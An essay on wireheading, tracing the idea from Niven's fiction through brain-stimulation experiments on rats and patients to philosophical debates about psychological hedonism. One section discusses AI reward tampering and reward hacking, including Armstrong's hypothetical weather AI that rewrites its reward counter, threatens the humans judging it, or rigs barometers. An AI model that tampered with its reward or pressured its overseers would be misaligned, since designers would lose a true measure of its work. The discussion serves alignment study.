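# Wireheading, and whether a capable optimiser would choose direct feelings over real achievements

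## What wireheading is, and the argument that a capable agent would choose it

Wireheading is the direct triggering of one's own pleasure or reward signal, in place of bringing about whatever that signal normally responds to. A person who runs an electric current into the pleasure centres of her brain is wireheading. So is a computer program that finds the memory cell holding its score and writes in a higher number. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, offers a picture that covers both: imagine a counter in the agent's head that fixes how satisfied the agent is, and then imagine something reaching in and turning the counter up. The agent is now very satisfied, although none of its goals has come about in the world. ("Agent" here means anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, whether a person, an animal or a machine.)

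Philosophers use the idea to ask whether people want anything besides good experiences. Computer scientists have a more practical worry, because they train many systems to increase a number, and a system that can change that number directly could raise it without doing its job.

The word comes from science fiction. Larry Niven's novella "The Organleggers" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging*, was retitled "Death by Ecstasy" in a collection the same year. In the opening scene, reprinted on AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page, the police of 2123 have found a former asteroid miner dead in an armchair. A cord runs from a wall socket to a small black cylinder sticking out of the top of his head. The cylinder is a "droud", the transformer of a "current addict". The man starved to death over several weeks, smiling the whole time. SFF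 Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) adds that people in Niven's world who get a droud know beforehand that they will become addicted.

The word "wirehead" may be a few years newer than the story. A contributor to the message-board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* checked the texts and found only "current addiction" in the 1969 novella, with "wirehead" appearing in a 1973 sequel, "The Defenseless Dead". Another contributor credits William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), but does so from memory and cites no page, so it is unclear who used the word first. The fiction was modelled on laboratory rats of the 1950s that pressed a bar to send current into their own brains.

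Writers on artificial intelligence adopted the word because a learning program can do something similar to what the rat did. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that such a program's action can increase its own reward, just as the rat's action did through the wire. He adds that a machine without a reward signal has no exact counterpart to the rat's wire. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* gives a more formal definition, in which an agent wireheads when it intervenes in the provision of its own reward, so that the reward no longer indicates what its designers meant it to. Some people also use the word for what a powerful AI might do to humans if ordered to make them happy, such as giving them heroin. The argument below concerns what an agent does to itself.

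### The terms

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. If a woman catches a bus to see her sister, catching the bus is an instrumental goal. Seeing her sister is a terminal goal if she wants it for no further reason.

A reward signal is the number that a learning system receives after acting, and from which the training procedure adjusts its behaviour. A machine that is learning handwriting might receive 1 for a sample that looks right and 0 for one that does not. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by high reward more likely: if rounder letters have tended to earn a 1, the machine comes to write rounder letters. Theorists usually write the objective as a discounted sum,

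r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum contains no term for handwriting. It would come out just as high if the 1s arrived for some other reason, and this is the opening through which wireheading enters the theory. (Whether a system that has gone through such training ends up *wanting* a high sum is a separate matter.)

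A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. A utility function that counts paperclips ranks a world with a thousand paperclips above a world with ten, even if the agent's camera would show the same picture in both.

### The argument in four premises

According to the efficiency argument, outward goods are only indirect means to feelings, so a capable agent would trigger the feelings directly. For example, roses give a moment of delight, power over other people gives a sense of security or importance, and the worship of a crowd gives a feeling of self-regard. All of these take a good deal of effort to get, and the worship may not last. If people want only the feelings, then pursuing outward goods is an inefficient way to get them. The argument has four premises.

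1. Ends: the agent ultimately wants only an internal state, so roses, power and worship matter to it only as triggers of that state.
2. Means: a capable agent can produce the state directly, more cheaply and more strongly than the triggers can.
3. Choice: the agent will take the cheaper route.
4. Settling: once it has the state, the agent will want nothing more from the world.

The internal state is a feeling in a person, while in a machine it is a high reading on the reward signal or on whatever internal test the machine uses to detect success.

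In a 2015 thread on the forum LessWrong, *[LINK] Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2*, participants discussed a popular article by Tim Urban in which an AI built to write cards becomes a threat to everyone. A commenter called pinyaka could not see why such a machine would stay interested in cards. Pinyaka liked mint choc ice cream a lot but, given the power to alter both body and surroundings, would work on the reward circuit rather than fill the world with ice cream, because the enjoyment came entirely from that circuit. Pinyaka saw no reason why a cleverer being would fail to notice the same about itself.

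Later in the exchange, pinyaka put the reasoning into steps. The AI is motivated by one or more components inside it, and it can modify those components. It will then find it easier to succeed by "modifying the internal criteria for success instead of turning the universe into" whatever its makers had in mind. pinyaka did not limit this claim to machines with an explicit reward. In the example of a robot that shoots blue objects with a laser, pinyaka held that hitting the object is instrumental, and that the robot's real goal is to get the answer "true" from the part of its program that checks whether the laser is hitting something blue. pinyaka put premise (1) in its most general form by claiming that all other values are instrumental and "only mashing your 'value met' button is terminal".

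Pinyaka's phrase about the criteria for success covers two different acts. In the first, which is wireheading proper, an agent keeps its standard of success but feeds it a false success. Its terminal goal stays the same, so a machine that wants high reward and seizes the reward line gets what it wanted all along. In the second, which pinyaka compared to becoming a monk, the agent replaces its standard with one that is trivially easy to meet. This changes the goal, so the agent needs a reason for the change that counts under its old goal. Premises (1) to (4) describe the first act. Pinyaka's argument relied at least as much on the second, and pinyaka eventually withdrew the argument in response to a reply about how an agent evaluates changes to its own goals.

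The thread also discusses social deference, which is close to power and worship. Pinyaka guessed that human beings have a reward system plus some circuits that set it off on a few specific cues, and listed "receiving social deference" among them, next to orgasms and insulin spikes. Another commenter objected that no sense organ detects deference, so the brain has to infer it from a model of other people, which is itself inferred from sight and hearing. Pinyaka asked why the result of an inference could not feed the reward system just as a taste does. That answer preserves premise (1) but raises a problem. An agent whose rewards depend on a rich model of other people already keeps track of the world, and it is unclear whether it cares about the model's output or about the people.

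The exchange is weak evidence about what anyone would do, because it contains no data. One participant pointed out that few people say they want to wirehead. Pinyaka thought that most would rewire their reward centres if they could, and when another commenter asked for support beyond introspection, cited the futures described in short stories. A third participant attributed the reluctance to signalling and social mores, and expected very many people to choose wireheading once it no longer killed or disabled them. The thread is valuable because the participants lay out their reasoning openly.

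Pinyaka also cautioned that pleasure and reward are different things. People coined "wirehead" for pleasure-seekers, and applying it to reward-seeking machines is an analogy that could break down. A reward signal is a number, and its definition doesn't imply that anyone feels it. So evidence that people want only pleasure would not show that machines want only reward, or vice versa.

The argument depends mostly on (1), because (3) is plausible only for the kind of agent that (1) describes. A politician might enjoy feeling powerful and also want a particular law passed. Stimulating her brain with an electric current would easily give her the feeling but would not get the law passed, so for her it is not an easier way to get the same thing. Capability appears only in (2), though it is what makes the conclusion seem inevitable. Greater skill puts both the shortcut and the longer route within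 the agent's reach, but it does not determine what the agent wants.

Premise (4) is a further claim, since an agent might take the shortcut and still want things from the world, such as electricity. Pinyaka gave two reasons to expect the agent to stop seeking anything more. The agent might care about the ratio of reward obtained to reward it can process, which has a maximum. Or it might pursue the strongest immediate reward and lose interest in the future, as some users of narcotics do. Pinyaka was less sure of the second reason, and granted that an AI would more probably try to secure whatever it valued over time.

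### Where wireheading ends and other reward hacking begins

Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend, whether or not the agent tampers with the channel that carries the reward. It is a wider category than wireheading, but people dispute where the line between them falls. The most useful guide is Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), which describes ways a weather-controlling AI might cheat when its designers reward it for raising air pressure.

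| What the AI does | What it interferes with | Wireheading, for Armstrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its internal reward counter | The record of the reward | Yes |
| Modifies the input wire to the counter | The delivery of the reward | Yes |
| Threatens the humans who decide what goes on the wire | The judges | Yes |
| Takes over the world's barometers and sets them to read high | The instruments | Yes |
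| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | The instruments' surroundings | Yes |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | The atmosphere | Not clearly; on his definition, no |

His definition depends on scale. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. A counter, a wire, a few officials and a set of barometers are all tiny compared with the atmosphere, so manipulating them counts as wireheading. Pumping out carbon dioxide does not, because it raises the pressure of the atmosphere itself. It would still be a catastrophe, and not what designers who hoped for better weather had in mind.

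The domes are hard to classify as wireheading or not. Each barometer works and correctly measures the pressure under its dome; the only problem is that the air there no longer represents the air anywhere else. Armstrong also notes that the domes could grow and merge until one covers the planet, which nobody would call wireheading, so some sizes in between must be ambiguous. One reader replied that the sequence is less smooth than it looks, because no reasonably simple utility function would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes.

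Other writers define wireheading differently. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one commenter reserved the word for a direct change to the reward value, which would include the counter and probably the wire but not the domes. Another had stopped using the word and divided reward hacking into gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward, and tampering, where it modifies that process. The agent can tamper with its reward function, its observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. Reward tampering in this sense is the technical counterpart of wireheading, and it covers most of the cases in the table. A contributor to *clarifying wireheading terminology* defined the classical case by the agent's reasoning. In that case, an AI considers interfering with its reward signal, sees that this would raise the signal, and does it for that reason.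 A program that merely stumbled on its own counter would not yet be a classical wirehead under this definition.

Wherever the border is drawn, whether an act is wireheading also depends on what somebody wanted the reward signal to stand for. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, describes an AI whose reward depends entirely on whether a human tester presses a button to signal good behaviour. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like plain wireheading. But suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave. The same behaviour by the same software is then a success. If premise (1) of the efficiency argument is true of an agent, the agent makes no mistake by its own standards when it wireheads. The failure belongs to its designers or, in the human case, is a failure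 only from the standpoint of evolution or of disappointed friends.

One commenter under *Defining AI wireheading* asked what the distinction was for, given that the remedy for every kind of reward hacking is a reward that matches the real goal. The distinction matters to the efficiency argument because premise (4) is credible only for wireheading. An agent that has set its own counter to the maximum might stop there, but an agent that raises the pressure with carbon dioxide gets its reward by changing the atmosphere, so it has every reason to carry on. The same is true of a program Armstrong discusses, which learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* by driving in circles and hitting the same targets for an ever-increasing score. He thinks this is probably not wireheading, since the boat is there to hit targets, though he would lean the other way if a similar trick turned up in a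 richer game such as *SimCity*, where the score stands for the building of a whole city. The boat found an easy route to reward, much as premise (3) would lead us to expect, but it had to keep acting on the game world to get that reward.

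## What direct stimulation of the brain does to people and animals

Premise (2) of the efficiency argument is that a capable agent can produce the feeling directly, with fewer resources and greater intensity than through roses or power. Experiments have tested this claim in brains since 1953, when James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, accidentally put an electrode into the wrong part of a rat's brain.

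Olds was aiming at the reticular formation, a part of the midbrain involved in sleep and waking, but the electrode ended up well forward of it. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, attributes the error to Olds's inexperience with the surgery. The rat died before anyone could recover its brain, so an X-ray of the skull is the only evidence of where the tip lay. Olds gave the rat a brief current whenever it entered one corner of a box, and it kept returning to that corner. By giving the current for each step in the right direction, he could soon steer the rat almost anywhere. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir that reprints Olds's own account, describes a further test, in which the rat had gone 24 hours without food. Olds baited both arms of a T-shaped platform with mash and gave the current halfway down the right arm. The rat ran to that point, stopped and never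 reached the food.

### The lever experiments

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and his colleague Peter Milner next let 15 rats with electrodes in different brain regions deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, they divided each session into half-minutes and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the midline of the forebrain, responded in 75–92% of the half-minutes when the current was on and 6–21% when it was off. A rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus responded in 4% in both conditions. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, never pressed when the current was on but responded in 21–31%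 of the half-minutes when it was off, so the current there was probably unpleasant.

The popular version of this experiment, in which rats press thousands of times an hour until they starve to death, combines several studies. The 1954 score could not distinguish frenzied pressing from slow pressing, because a rat pressing once every half-minute would have scored 100%. The first rat that Olds put in a lever box pressed about once every five seconds, and when he cut the current after thirty minutes, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The 1954 rats could not have starved, because they ate normally outside the box and their sessions with the current on totalled 6 to 12 hours over several days.

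The very high rates come from later work reviewed in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958). They varied enormously with the electrode's position.

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Any, with no current (after the first hour) | about 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just ahead of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
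| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

Olds used more complex tasks to show that rats worked hard to get the current, and that it didn't merely set off a kind of seizure in which the paw kept pressing the lever. Hungry rats learned a maze for the current almost as fast as other hungry rats learned it for food, and by the end they ran it just as quickly. Their first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four, although they had not yet received any current that day. In another apparatus, a rat got three stimulations at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at the other. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks to the feet for the current than rats that had not eaten for a day put up with for food.

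### When rats choose current over food

Rats sometimes neglect food for brain stimulation, to the point of starving, but in the experiments that show this, food is available for only a short time each day, and stimulation is available at the same time. In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) kept 16 rats without water for 23½ hours a day, then gave them thirty minutes with two levers, one for water and one for brain stimulation. Eight rats almost wholly neglected the water for the four days of the test, while the other eight went on drinking. When Rossi and Stutz repeated the procedure with food, the same eight rats neglected the food and the others ate.

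The two groups differed mostly in where the electrode lay. In seven of the eight self-deprivers it was in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and in the eighth it was in the ventral tegmental area, where fibres of that tract converge. None of the rats that kept eating had an electrode in the bundle. The self-deprivers had also pressed faster for the current before they had to choose between it and food or water. Rossi and Stutz concluded that the current was a stronger reward than the food, though they conceded that they could not separate the effect of the reward's strength from that of the electrode's location.

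As a control, the researchers recorded the timing of each rat's stimulation during the contest and later played it back. The rat received the same pattern of current without having to press for it, and only the food or water lever worked. Under these conditions, the self-deprivers worked for food and water about as much as they had before the contest.

This bears on premise (4), that an agent which has the feeling will want nothing more from the world. A hungry rat that received the current without having to press for it still ate. It had gone without food earlier because pressing took up the half-hour in which it could have eaten. If the current had made the rat feel fed, the rat should also have eaten less when it didn't have to press.

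### Whether the current loses its hold

An agent that relied on direct stimulation would need the effect to last. But the agent might temporarily have had enough, as people do after eating (satiation), or repeated use might weaken the effect, as happens with many drugs (tolerance).

How soon an animal has had enough stimulation depends on where the electrode is. Olds gave rats continuous access for 48 hours. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down early. One of them pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24.

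The rats in these studies developed little tolerance to stimulation. Rats tested for an hour a day usually kept up the same rate for as many months as Olds tested them, and one responded the same way to the same currents every day for eight months. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, left the current available to one rat around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, roughly 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when they ended the session. It must still have paused to drink, because no rat survives 20 days without water.

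Brain stimulation can have lasting appeal, but more current is not always a better reward. Stein and Ray gave rats two levers that delivered identical bursts of current, except that one slightly raised the strength of the next burst and the other slightly lowered it. The records of two rats in *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* show them switching levers now and then, over four and six hours, which kept the current within a fairly narrow band. If more current were always more rewarding, a simple maximiser of reward would have kept pressing the lever that raised it. This doesn't quite show that the rats preferred a moderate pleasure, because a stronger current spreads further from the tip of the electrode and may reach areas where stimulation is unpleasant. Olds suspected that this happened in the middle of the hypothalamus, where pressing dipped as he raised the current.

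### Two patients

Rats can't report what they feel, and there are few recorded human cases. The most famous comes from an experiment that nobody should have carried out. In the early 1970s Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old gay man known in the literature as B-19. Charles Moan and Heath published the case in 1972. They aimed to make him heterosexual by pairing stimulation of his septal area with heterosexual stimuli, and they arranged for a woman to have sex with him in the laboratory as part of the procedure.

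When B-19 controlled the button, he pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session. He protested whenever the experimenters took the unit away and pleaded for a few more presses. Moan and Heath wrote that he reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and that the current aroused him sexually. Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, two neuroscientists who study pleasure, have since questioned how much pleasure he felt. They point out that the published account quotes no exclamation of delight from him, and that it best documents his urge to press again and his sexual arousal, neither of which the button satisfied. Their doubt is reasonable, though the lack of quotations is weak evidence against a reported feeling. Another reason for doubt is that his testimony was recorded by experimenters whose plan required the current to be pleasant.

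Russell Portenoy and colleagues described the other case in 1986. Doctors had placed an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain, and she could operate the stimulator at home. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, without orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her own hygiene. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current, and tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, then demanded it back. Over time she also had attacks of anxiety when she used it.

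The doctors described the woman's sensations as pleasurable, so the case does not show wanting without pleasure. But she asked her family to block her access to the stimulation, which she would have had no reason to do if it were an efficient route to what she ultimately wanted. Her behaviour looks much more like an addiction that she partly recognised.

Other patients reacted less strongly. A psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning mentions a neurosurgeon who put electrodes into the reward areas of violent patients. They reported only mild pleasure, and the stimulation did not drive them to a frenzy. The two earlier cases became famous because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to what an average patient would do.

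### Liking and wanting

Norgren explains that psychologists in the 1950s treated "reinforcement" (whatever makes an animal repeat an action) as another word for reward, and took reward to mean pleasure. To early researchers, an animal that pressed a lever for current therefore seemed by definition to feel pleasure. Olds was more careful in one passage of his 1956 account, where he wrote that the lever turned the strength of the animal's "desire" into a countable rate.

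Desire and pleasure usually occur together, so researchers needed a separate measure of each to distinguish them. In the theory of Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson, liking is the pleasure a thing gives, and wanting is the motivation to pursue it. Researchers measure a rat's wanting by how much effort it will spend. *On the physiology of jouissance* describes how they use its facial reactions to measure liking. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar water and gapes when it tastes something bitter. Human babies make similar faces, which is part of the case for treating these reactions as signs of pleasure or disgust. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can check it against what the rat feels.

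Measured this way, pleasure seems to depend little on dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists had regarded as the brain's pleasure signal. In 1998 Berridge and Robinson reported removing nearly all the dopamine from the relevant regions of rats' brains. The rats would not seek food or even eat what lay in front of them, and had to be fed through a tube, yet their faces responded to sugar as before. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on lost pleasure, cites studies in which extra dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, but did not reliably change their liking reactions.

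According to Berridge's 2018 review, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine in the brain, does not make ordinary people rate their feelings as more pleasant. When amphetamine or L-DOPA causes a surge of dopamine, the size of the surge correlates only weakly with how much people like the drug, but it correlates with how much they want more of it.

Rewarding stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle also releases dopamine, so the early "pleasure centres" may largely have been centres of wanting. Some of the oldest findings fit this reading better than the original one. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat whose electrode made it eat would also press at a high rate for the same current. Eating is what one would expect if the current makes food more attractive, but it would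 be odd if the current already delivered the enjoyment of food. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this in 1991 by watching the faces of rats whose electrodes made them eat. By that measure, the current did not make sugar any more enjoyable.

The rat that fell asleep after seven useless presses fits too, because a single free burst of current was enough to start it pressing again. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of self-stimulation research, describes this "priming effect", in which recent stimulation energises the pursuit of more. On this account, each burst both rewards the last press and creates some of the desire for the next. Priming cannot fully explain the behaviour, however, because the maze rats ran for the current each morning before they had received any. They must have remembered that there was something worth having at the end.

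The current's effect also depends on the state of the body. At some sites, Olds's rats pressed more when hungry. A castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus pressed readily for a weak current when it had plenty of testosterone, but ignored a current more than three times as strong when it had little. These electrodes seem to have acted through particular appetites, since a current that simply produced pleasure ought to work regardless of hunger or hormone levels.

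More recent work on people points the same way. Rats that press for stimulation are in some respects the opposite of people with depression, who struggle to pursue anything. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* draws on that contrast in discussing stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle as a treatment for depression that has resisted other therapies. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on three severely depressed patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives much of the dopamine this circuit releases. Shortly after the current was turned on, one patient said he noticed no change, but within a minute he remarked that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and meant to go. He went the next day. Another patient wanted to take up bowling again. The study had only three patients, and doctors controlled the current, so neither of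 these two could have become a compulsive presser. Still, stimulating a "pleasure centre" made them want to go out and do things, which is nearly the opposite of what premise (4) predicts.

### What the pressing is evidence for

Compulsive pressing shows that electrical stimulation can take over behaviour, but not that the animal gets the feeling it was after, which the efficiency argument requires. Stimulation that acts on wanting makes an agent return to the button whether or not pressing it gives the agent anything. The woman who begged her family to hide her stimulator had acquired a powerful motive that competed with her goals, not an easier way to achieve them. Her case, like that of the starving rats, is evidence about addiction, and only weak evidence of what a clear-headed agent would choose.

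If value is defined by choice, one could fairly object that the rats' 7,000 presses an hour are still the best evidence of what they value, despite a few facial expressions. But premise (1) is a claim about feelings. Anyone who defends it by redefining value as "whatever the agent presses for" gives up that claim, and with it the reason for thinking that roses and worship are only indirect ways of getting feelings.

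This evidence doesn't refute premise (2), because some direct interventions do seem to produce liking. *On the physiology of jouissance* lists opioid "hot spots", small regions where the brain's own opium-like chemicals act, in the shell of the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and the parabrachial nucleus of the brainstem. Injecting an opioid-like drug into some of these spots makes a rat lick its lips more at the taste of sugar. But the drug amplifies the pleasure of something the rat is already tasting, which is a weaker effect than producing pleasure from nothing. The 1986 patient's erotic sensations and B-19's reported warmth are better evidence that a current alone can feel good, because there was nothing external to enjoy, at least when nobody else was involved.

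How good the stimulation feels is much less certain. None of these cases compares its pleasure with that of the best ordinary experiences, so almost the only evidence for "more strongly" in premise (2) is how vigorously subjects pressed for stimulation. That is an unreliable measure of pleasure, because subjects can want something more than they like it. "More cheaply" is also doubtful for anyone who needs brain surgery first, though a sufficiently capable agent could presumably reduce that cost.

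The neuroscience does not rule out that such an agent might also find the right sites and stimulate them without disturbing the rest of its motivation. But it could not choose those sites by how eagerly it went back to them, because it would return as eagerly to an electrode that produced only wanting as to one that produced bliss.

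## Whether roses, power and worship are wanted only for the feelings they cause

A person who could find the right sites in her own brain would still need a reason to spend her life stimulating them. According to premise (1), she has one, because feelings are all she ever ultimately wanted. Applied to human beings, this premise is psychological hedonism, the old doctrine that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. Ethical hedonism is the separate claim that only pleasure is good in itself. Someone could accept that claim and still think that people ultimately desire many other things.

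Psychological hedonism has two versions, which Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, calls intrinsic and reductive. An intrinsic hedonist thinks that a man who wants a new watch wants it only as a means to pleasure. A reductive hedonist thinks that what the man calls wanting a watch is really wanting the pleasure he connects with owning one. Hardly anyone seems to have clearly defended the reductive version in print, and the efficiency argument doesn't need it, because calling roses an indirect means to a feeling grants that people want roses as a means.

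### The case for psychological hedonism

People normally feel pleased when they get what they want. Tilley often hears people use this to argue for hedonism. They reason that such a regular connection must have an explanation, and that the best one is that people want pleasure, are good at foreseeing which things will provide it, and so come to want those things.

Another approach is to keep asking someone why she wants what she wants. Her last answer may name a feeling or something else. The woman who caught a bus to see her sister may say that she enjoys her sister's company, and it seems silly to ask why she wants enjoyment. But if the sister is ill and alone, "because she needs someone" also sounds like a complete answer.

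In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a LessWrong post, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that happiness is only one of the things he wants. A commenter replied that the last reason in any chain of reasons for wanting something must be happiness, as a "conceptual convention". This keeps the claim that people ultimately want only happiness, but gives up the claim that happiness is a feeling. Defining value as whatever a rat presses a lever for likewise gives up the claim about feelings. If a woman ultimately wants her sister to recover, then her "happiness" in this sense is the recovery itself, which an electrode in her brain cannot produce.

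The most scientific-sounding argument that people want things only for the feelings they cause starts from how people learn. They repeat what felt good and drop what disappointed them. A boy who takes up the violin and never enjoys it will probably stop. Since brains plainly learn from reward, it may seem unnecessary to suppose that they also have a separate capacity for valuing things in themselves. It would be simpler to say that the boy wanted enjoyment all along and guessed wrong about where to find it.

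### Butler's objection

The best-known reply comes from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. In *Five Sermons*, he contrasts self-love, which aims at one's own happiness, with particular appetites and passions, which aim at things outside. Hunger aims at food. Self-love may also lead a person to food, but only as a means to happiness. Butler thinks that people have both kinds of motive, and that getting things would give them no pleasure if they had only self-love. Without an appetite for one thing more than another, they would get no delight "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone", in the wording that Tilley quotes.

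Tilley reconstructs the argument in two steps:

1. Some external things give us pleasure because we get something we already desired, and the pleasure could not occur otherwise.
2. Therefore we sometimes desire external things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure they give.

"External" here means anything except one's own pleasure, so even sleep counts. The claim is only about "some" pleasures, because a cool breeze can please a person who wasn't wishing for one. A football result is a good example of what Butler had in mind. A spectator who doesn't care which side wins gets no thrill when the home team wins, because the thrill depends on having wanted that result.

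Many philosophers have thought that this refutes hedonism. The philosopher Elliott Sober showed that it does not, at least against the intrinsic version. In the hedonist's account, events happen in this order:

expectation of pleasure → desire for the thing → getting the thing → pleasure.

Butler's premise is that the pleasure of getting something depends on having wanted it. The hedonist can accept this and still claim that the desire came from an expectation of pleasure. A man might start supporting a football team because a friend has told him how much fun it is to care about the result. His pleasure when the team wins depends on his wanting it to win, as Butler held, but he came to want it because he expected pleasure.

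The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap in 1751, with a neglected argument that Tilley revived. Kames reasoned that if doing a kindness will gratify me only when I want to do it, I cannot expect the gratification until I have the desire, so the expectation comes too late to explain the desire. But a person can expect pleasure from something she does not yet want, because someone she trusts recommends it or because it resembles things that have pleased her before. Tilley also tries a weaker version, on which a person cannot have *strong* evidence of the pleasure until she has the desire. This fails too, because if a thing closely resembles many others that have always pleased her, she has strong evidence, even before she wants it, that it will please her.

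Butler's argument is even weaker against a committed reductive hedonist, who will read "desire for food" in the first step as "desire for the pleasure I connect with food". The premise then mentions only a desire for pleasure, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Butler can't insist on the ordinary reading without assuming what he set out to prove.

What Butler's premise can do is remove the main support for hedonism. Suppose a woman's brother recovers from an illness and she is overjoyed. If Butler is right about cases like this, she is overjoyed because she wanted him to recover and he did. That explanation works equally well whether she wanted his recovery for the joy it would bring her or simply wanted him to be well. Her joy is therefore no evidence of a hedonistic motive. The point can be put in terms of probability. Let J be the fact that people normally enjoy getting what they want,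 H the hypothesis that they ultimately want only pleasure, and N the hypothesis that they also want some other things for themselves. Learning J multiplies the odds of H against N by

P(J | H) / P(J | N).

If getting what one wants tends to bring pleasure, whatever the reason for wanting it, then J is about as likely under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and J hardly changes the odds.

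So the fact that getting X feels good does not imply that I want X for the feeling, and it isn't much of a reason to think so. Tilley makes this point without the probabilities, and adds that it depends on Butler's premise, which he finds plausible but does not try to prove. Hedonism could still be true, but we would need other evidence to support it.

### What a desire is about, and where it came from

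The argument from learning treats the cause of a desire as if it were the desire's object, which weakens it as a candidate for that evidence. Suppose a father is waiting for his daughter to come back from a climb. The object of his desire is her safe return. If she gets down safely and he hears of it, he will feel relief. The causes of his desire presumably include natural selection, which favoured parents who protected their children, and the years he has spent with her.

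If a man wants a woman to get off a mountain safely, his relief and her safety can occur separately. If someone phones with a false report that she is down, he feels relief, although what he wanted has not happened. If she is safe in a hut with a dead phone, what he wanted has happened, but he goes on worrying. A sedative could be an efficient way to relieve him, but it would do nothing to make her safe.

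The cause of a desire can differ from its object. Evolution may have made fathers love their children because this spread their genes, but that doesn't mean a father secretly wants more copies of his genes in the next generation. Similarly, if a girl came to love the violin because her early lessons were fun, it doesn't follow that she now wants it only for the fun. Rewards may have shaped nearly everything people want, yet people may still want the things themselves, such as music, safe children and flood defences.

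Pleasure can also help to cause a desire more immediately. Someone may enjoy imagining a friend's surprise, and that pleasure may move her to plan a party. The pleasure comes from the thought of the party, before it happens, and she doesn't need to be aiming at any further pleasure for herself. She might truthfully say that she is planning it because the idea delights her, but that wouldn't make her own pleasure the goal.

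The father's desire could still be for relief. Learning may have produced people who want only relief and mistake that desire for concern. But anyone who believes this needs evidence about what the desires are for. It isn't enough that satisfying them is pleasant or that past rewards shaped them.

One act can serve several ends. Yudkowsky gives the example of taking ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. He values the pain relief, but he also values it as a way to get on with the post. A hedonist who wants to reduce all value to happiness therefore has to show that happiness is the only consideration in every decision, not just that it is always a consideration, or even always the weightiest. Yudkowsky credits this point to a paper by Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson.

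### What people would pay for the feeling alone

Yudkowsky's post begins with a conversation that suggests a way to test the premise. The futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible, but that he himself would never willingly take one. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and gave it as a reason to make sure he never took one.

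Suppose a seller offers a pill that gives the feeling without the real thing. The feeling is as strong and lasts as long as the one the real thing would cause, and the buyer's later feelings will be the same either way. If premise (1) is true of the buyer, she should pay as much for the pill as for the real thing. If she would pay more for the real thing, she wants something besides the feelings. Without the condition about later feelings, a hedonist could explain any difference in price by later pleasures or pains.

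People want a rose partly for the pleasure of its smell and appearance, and for that part a pill or a supermarket rose is a fair substitute. When a woman gets a rose from her lover, much of her delight comes from believing that he thought of her and wanted to please her. For a similar reason, one commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that a pill for the joy of achievement could work at all, because the user's mind would search for the accomplishment, as a tongue feels for a missing tooth, and find nothing.

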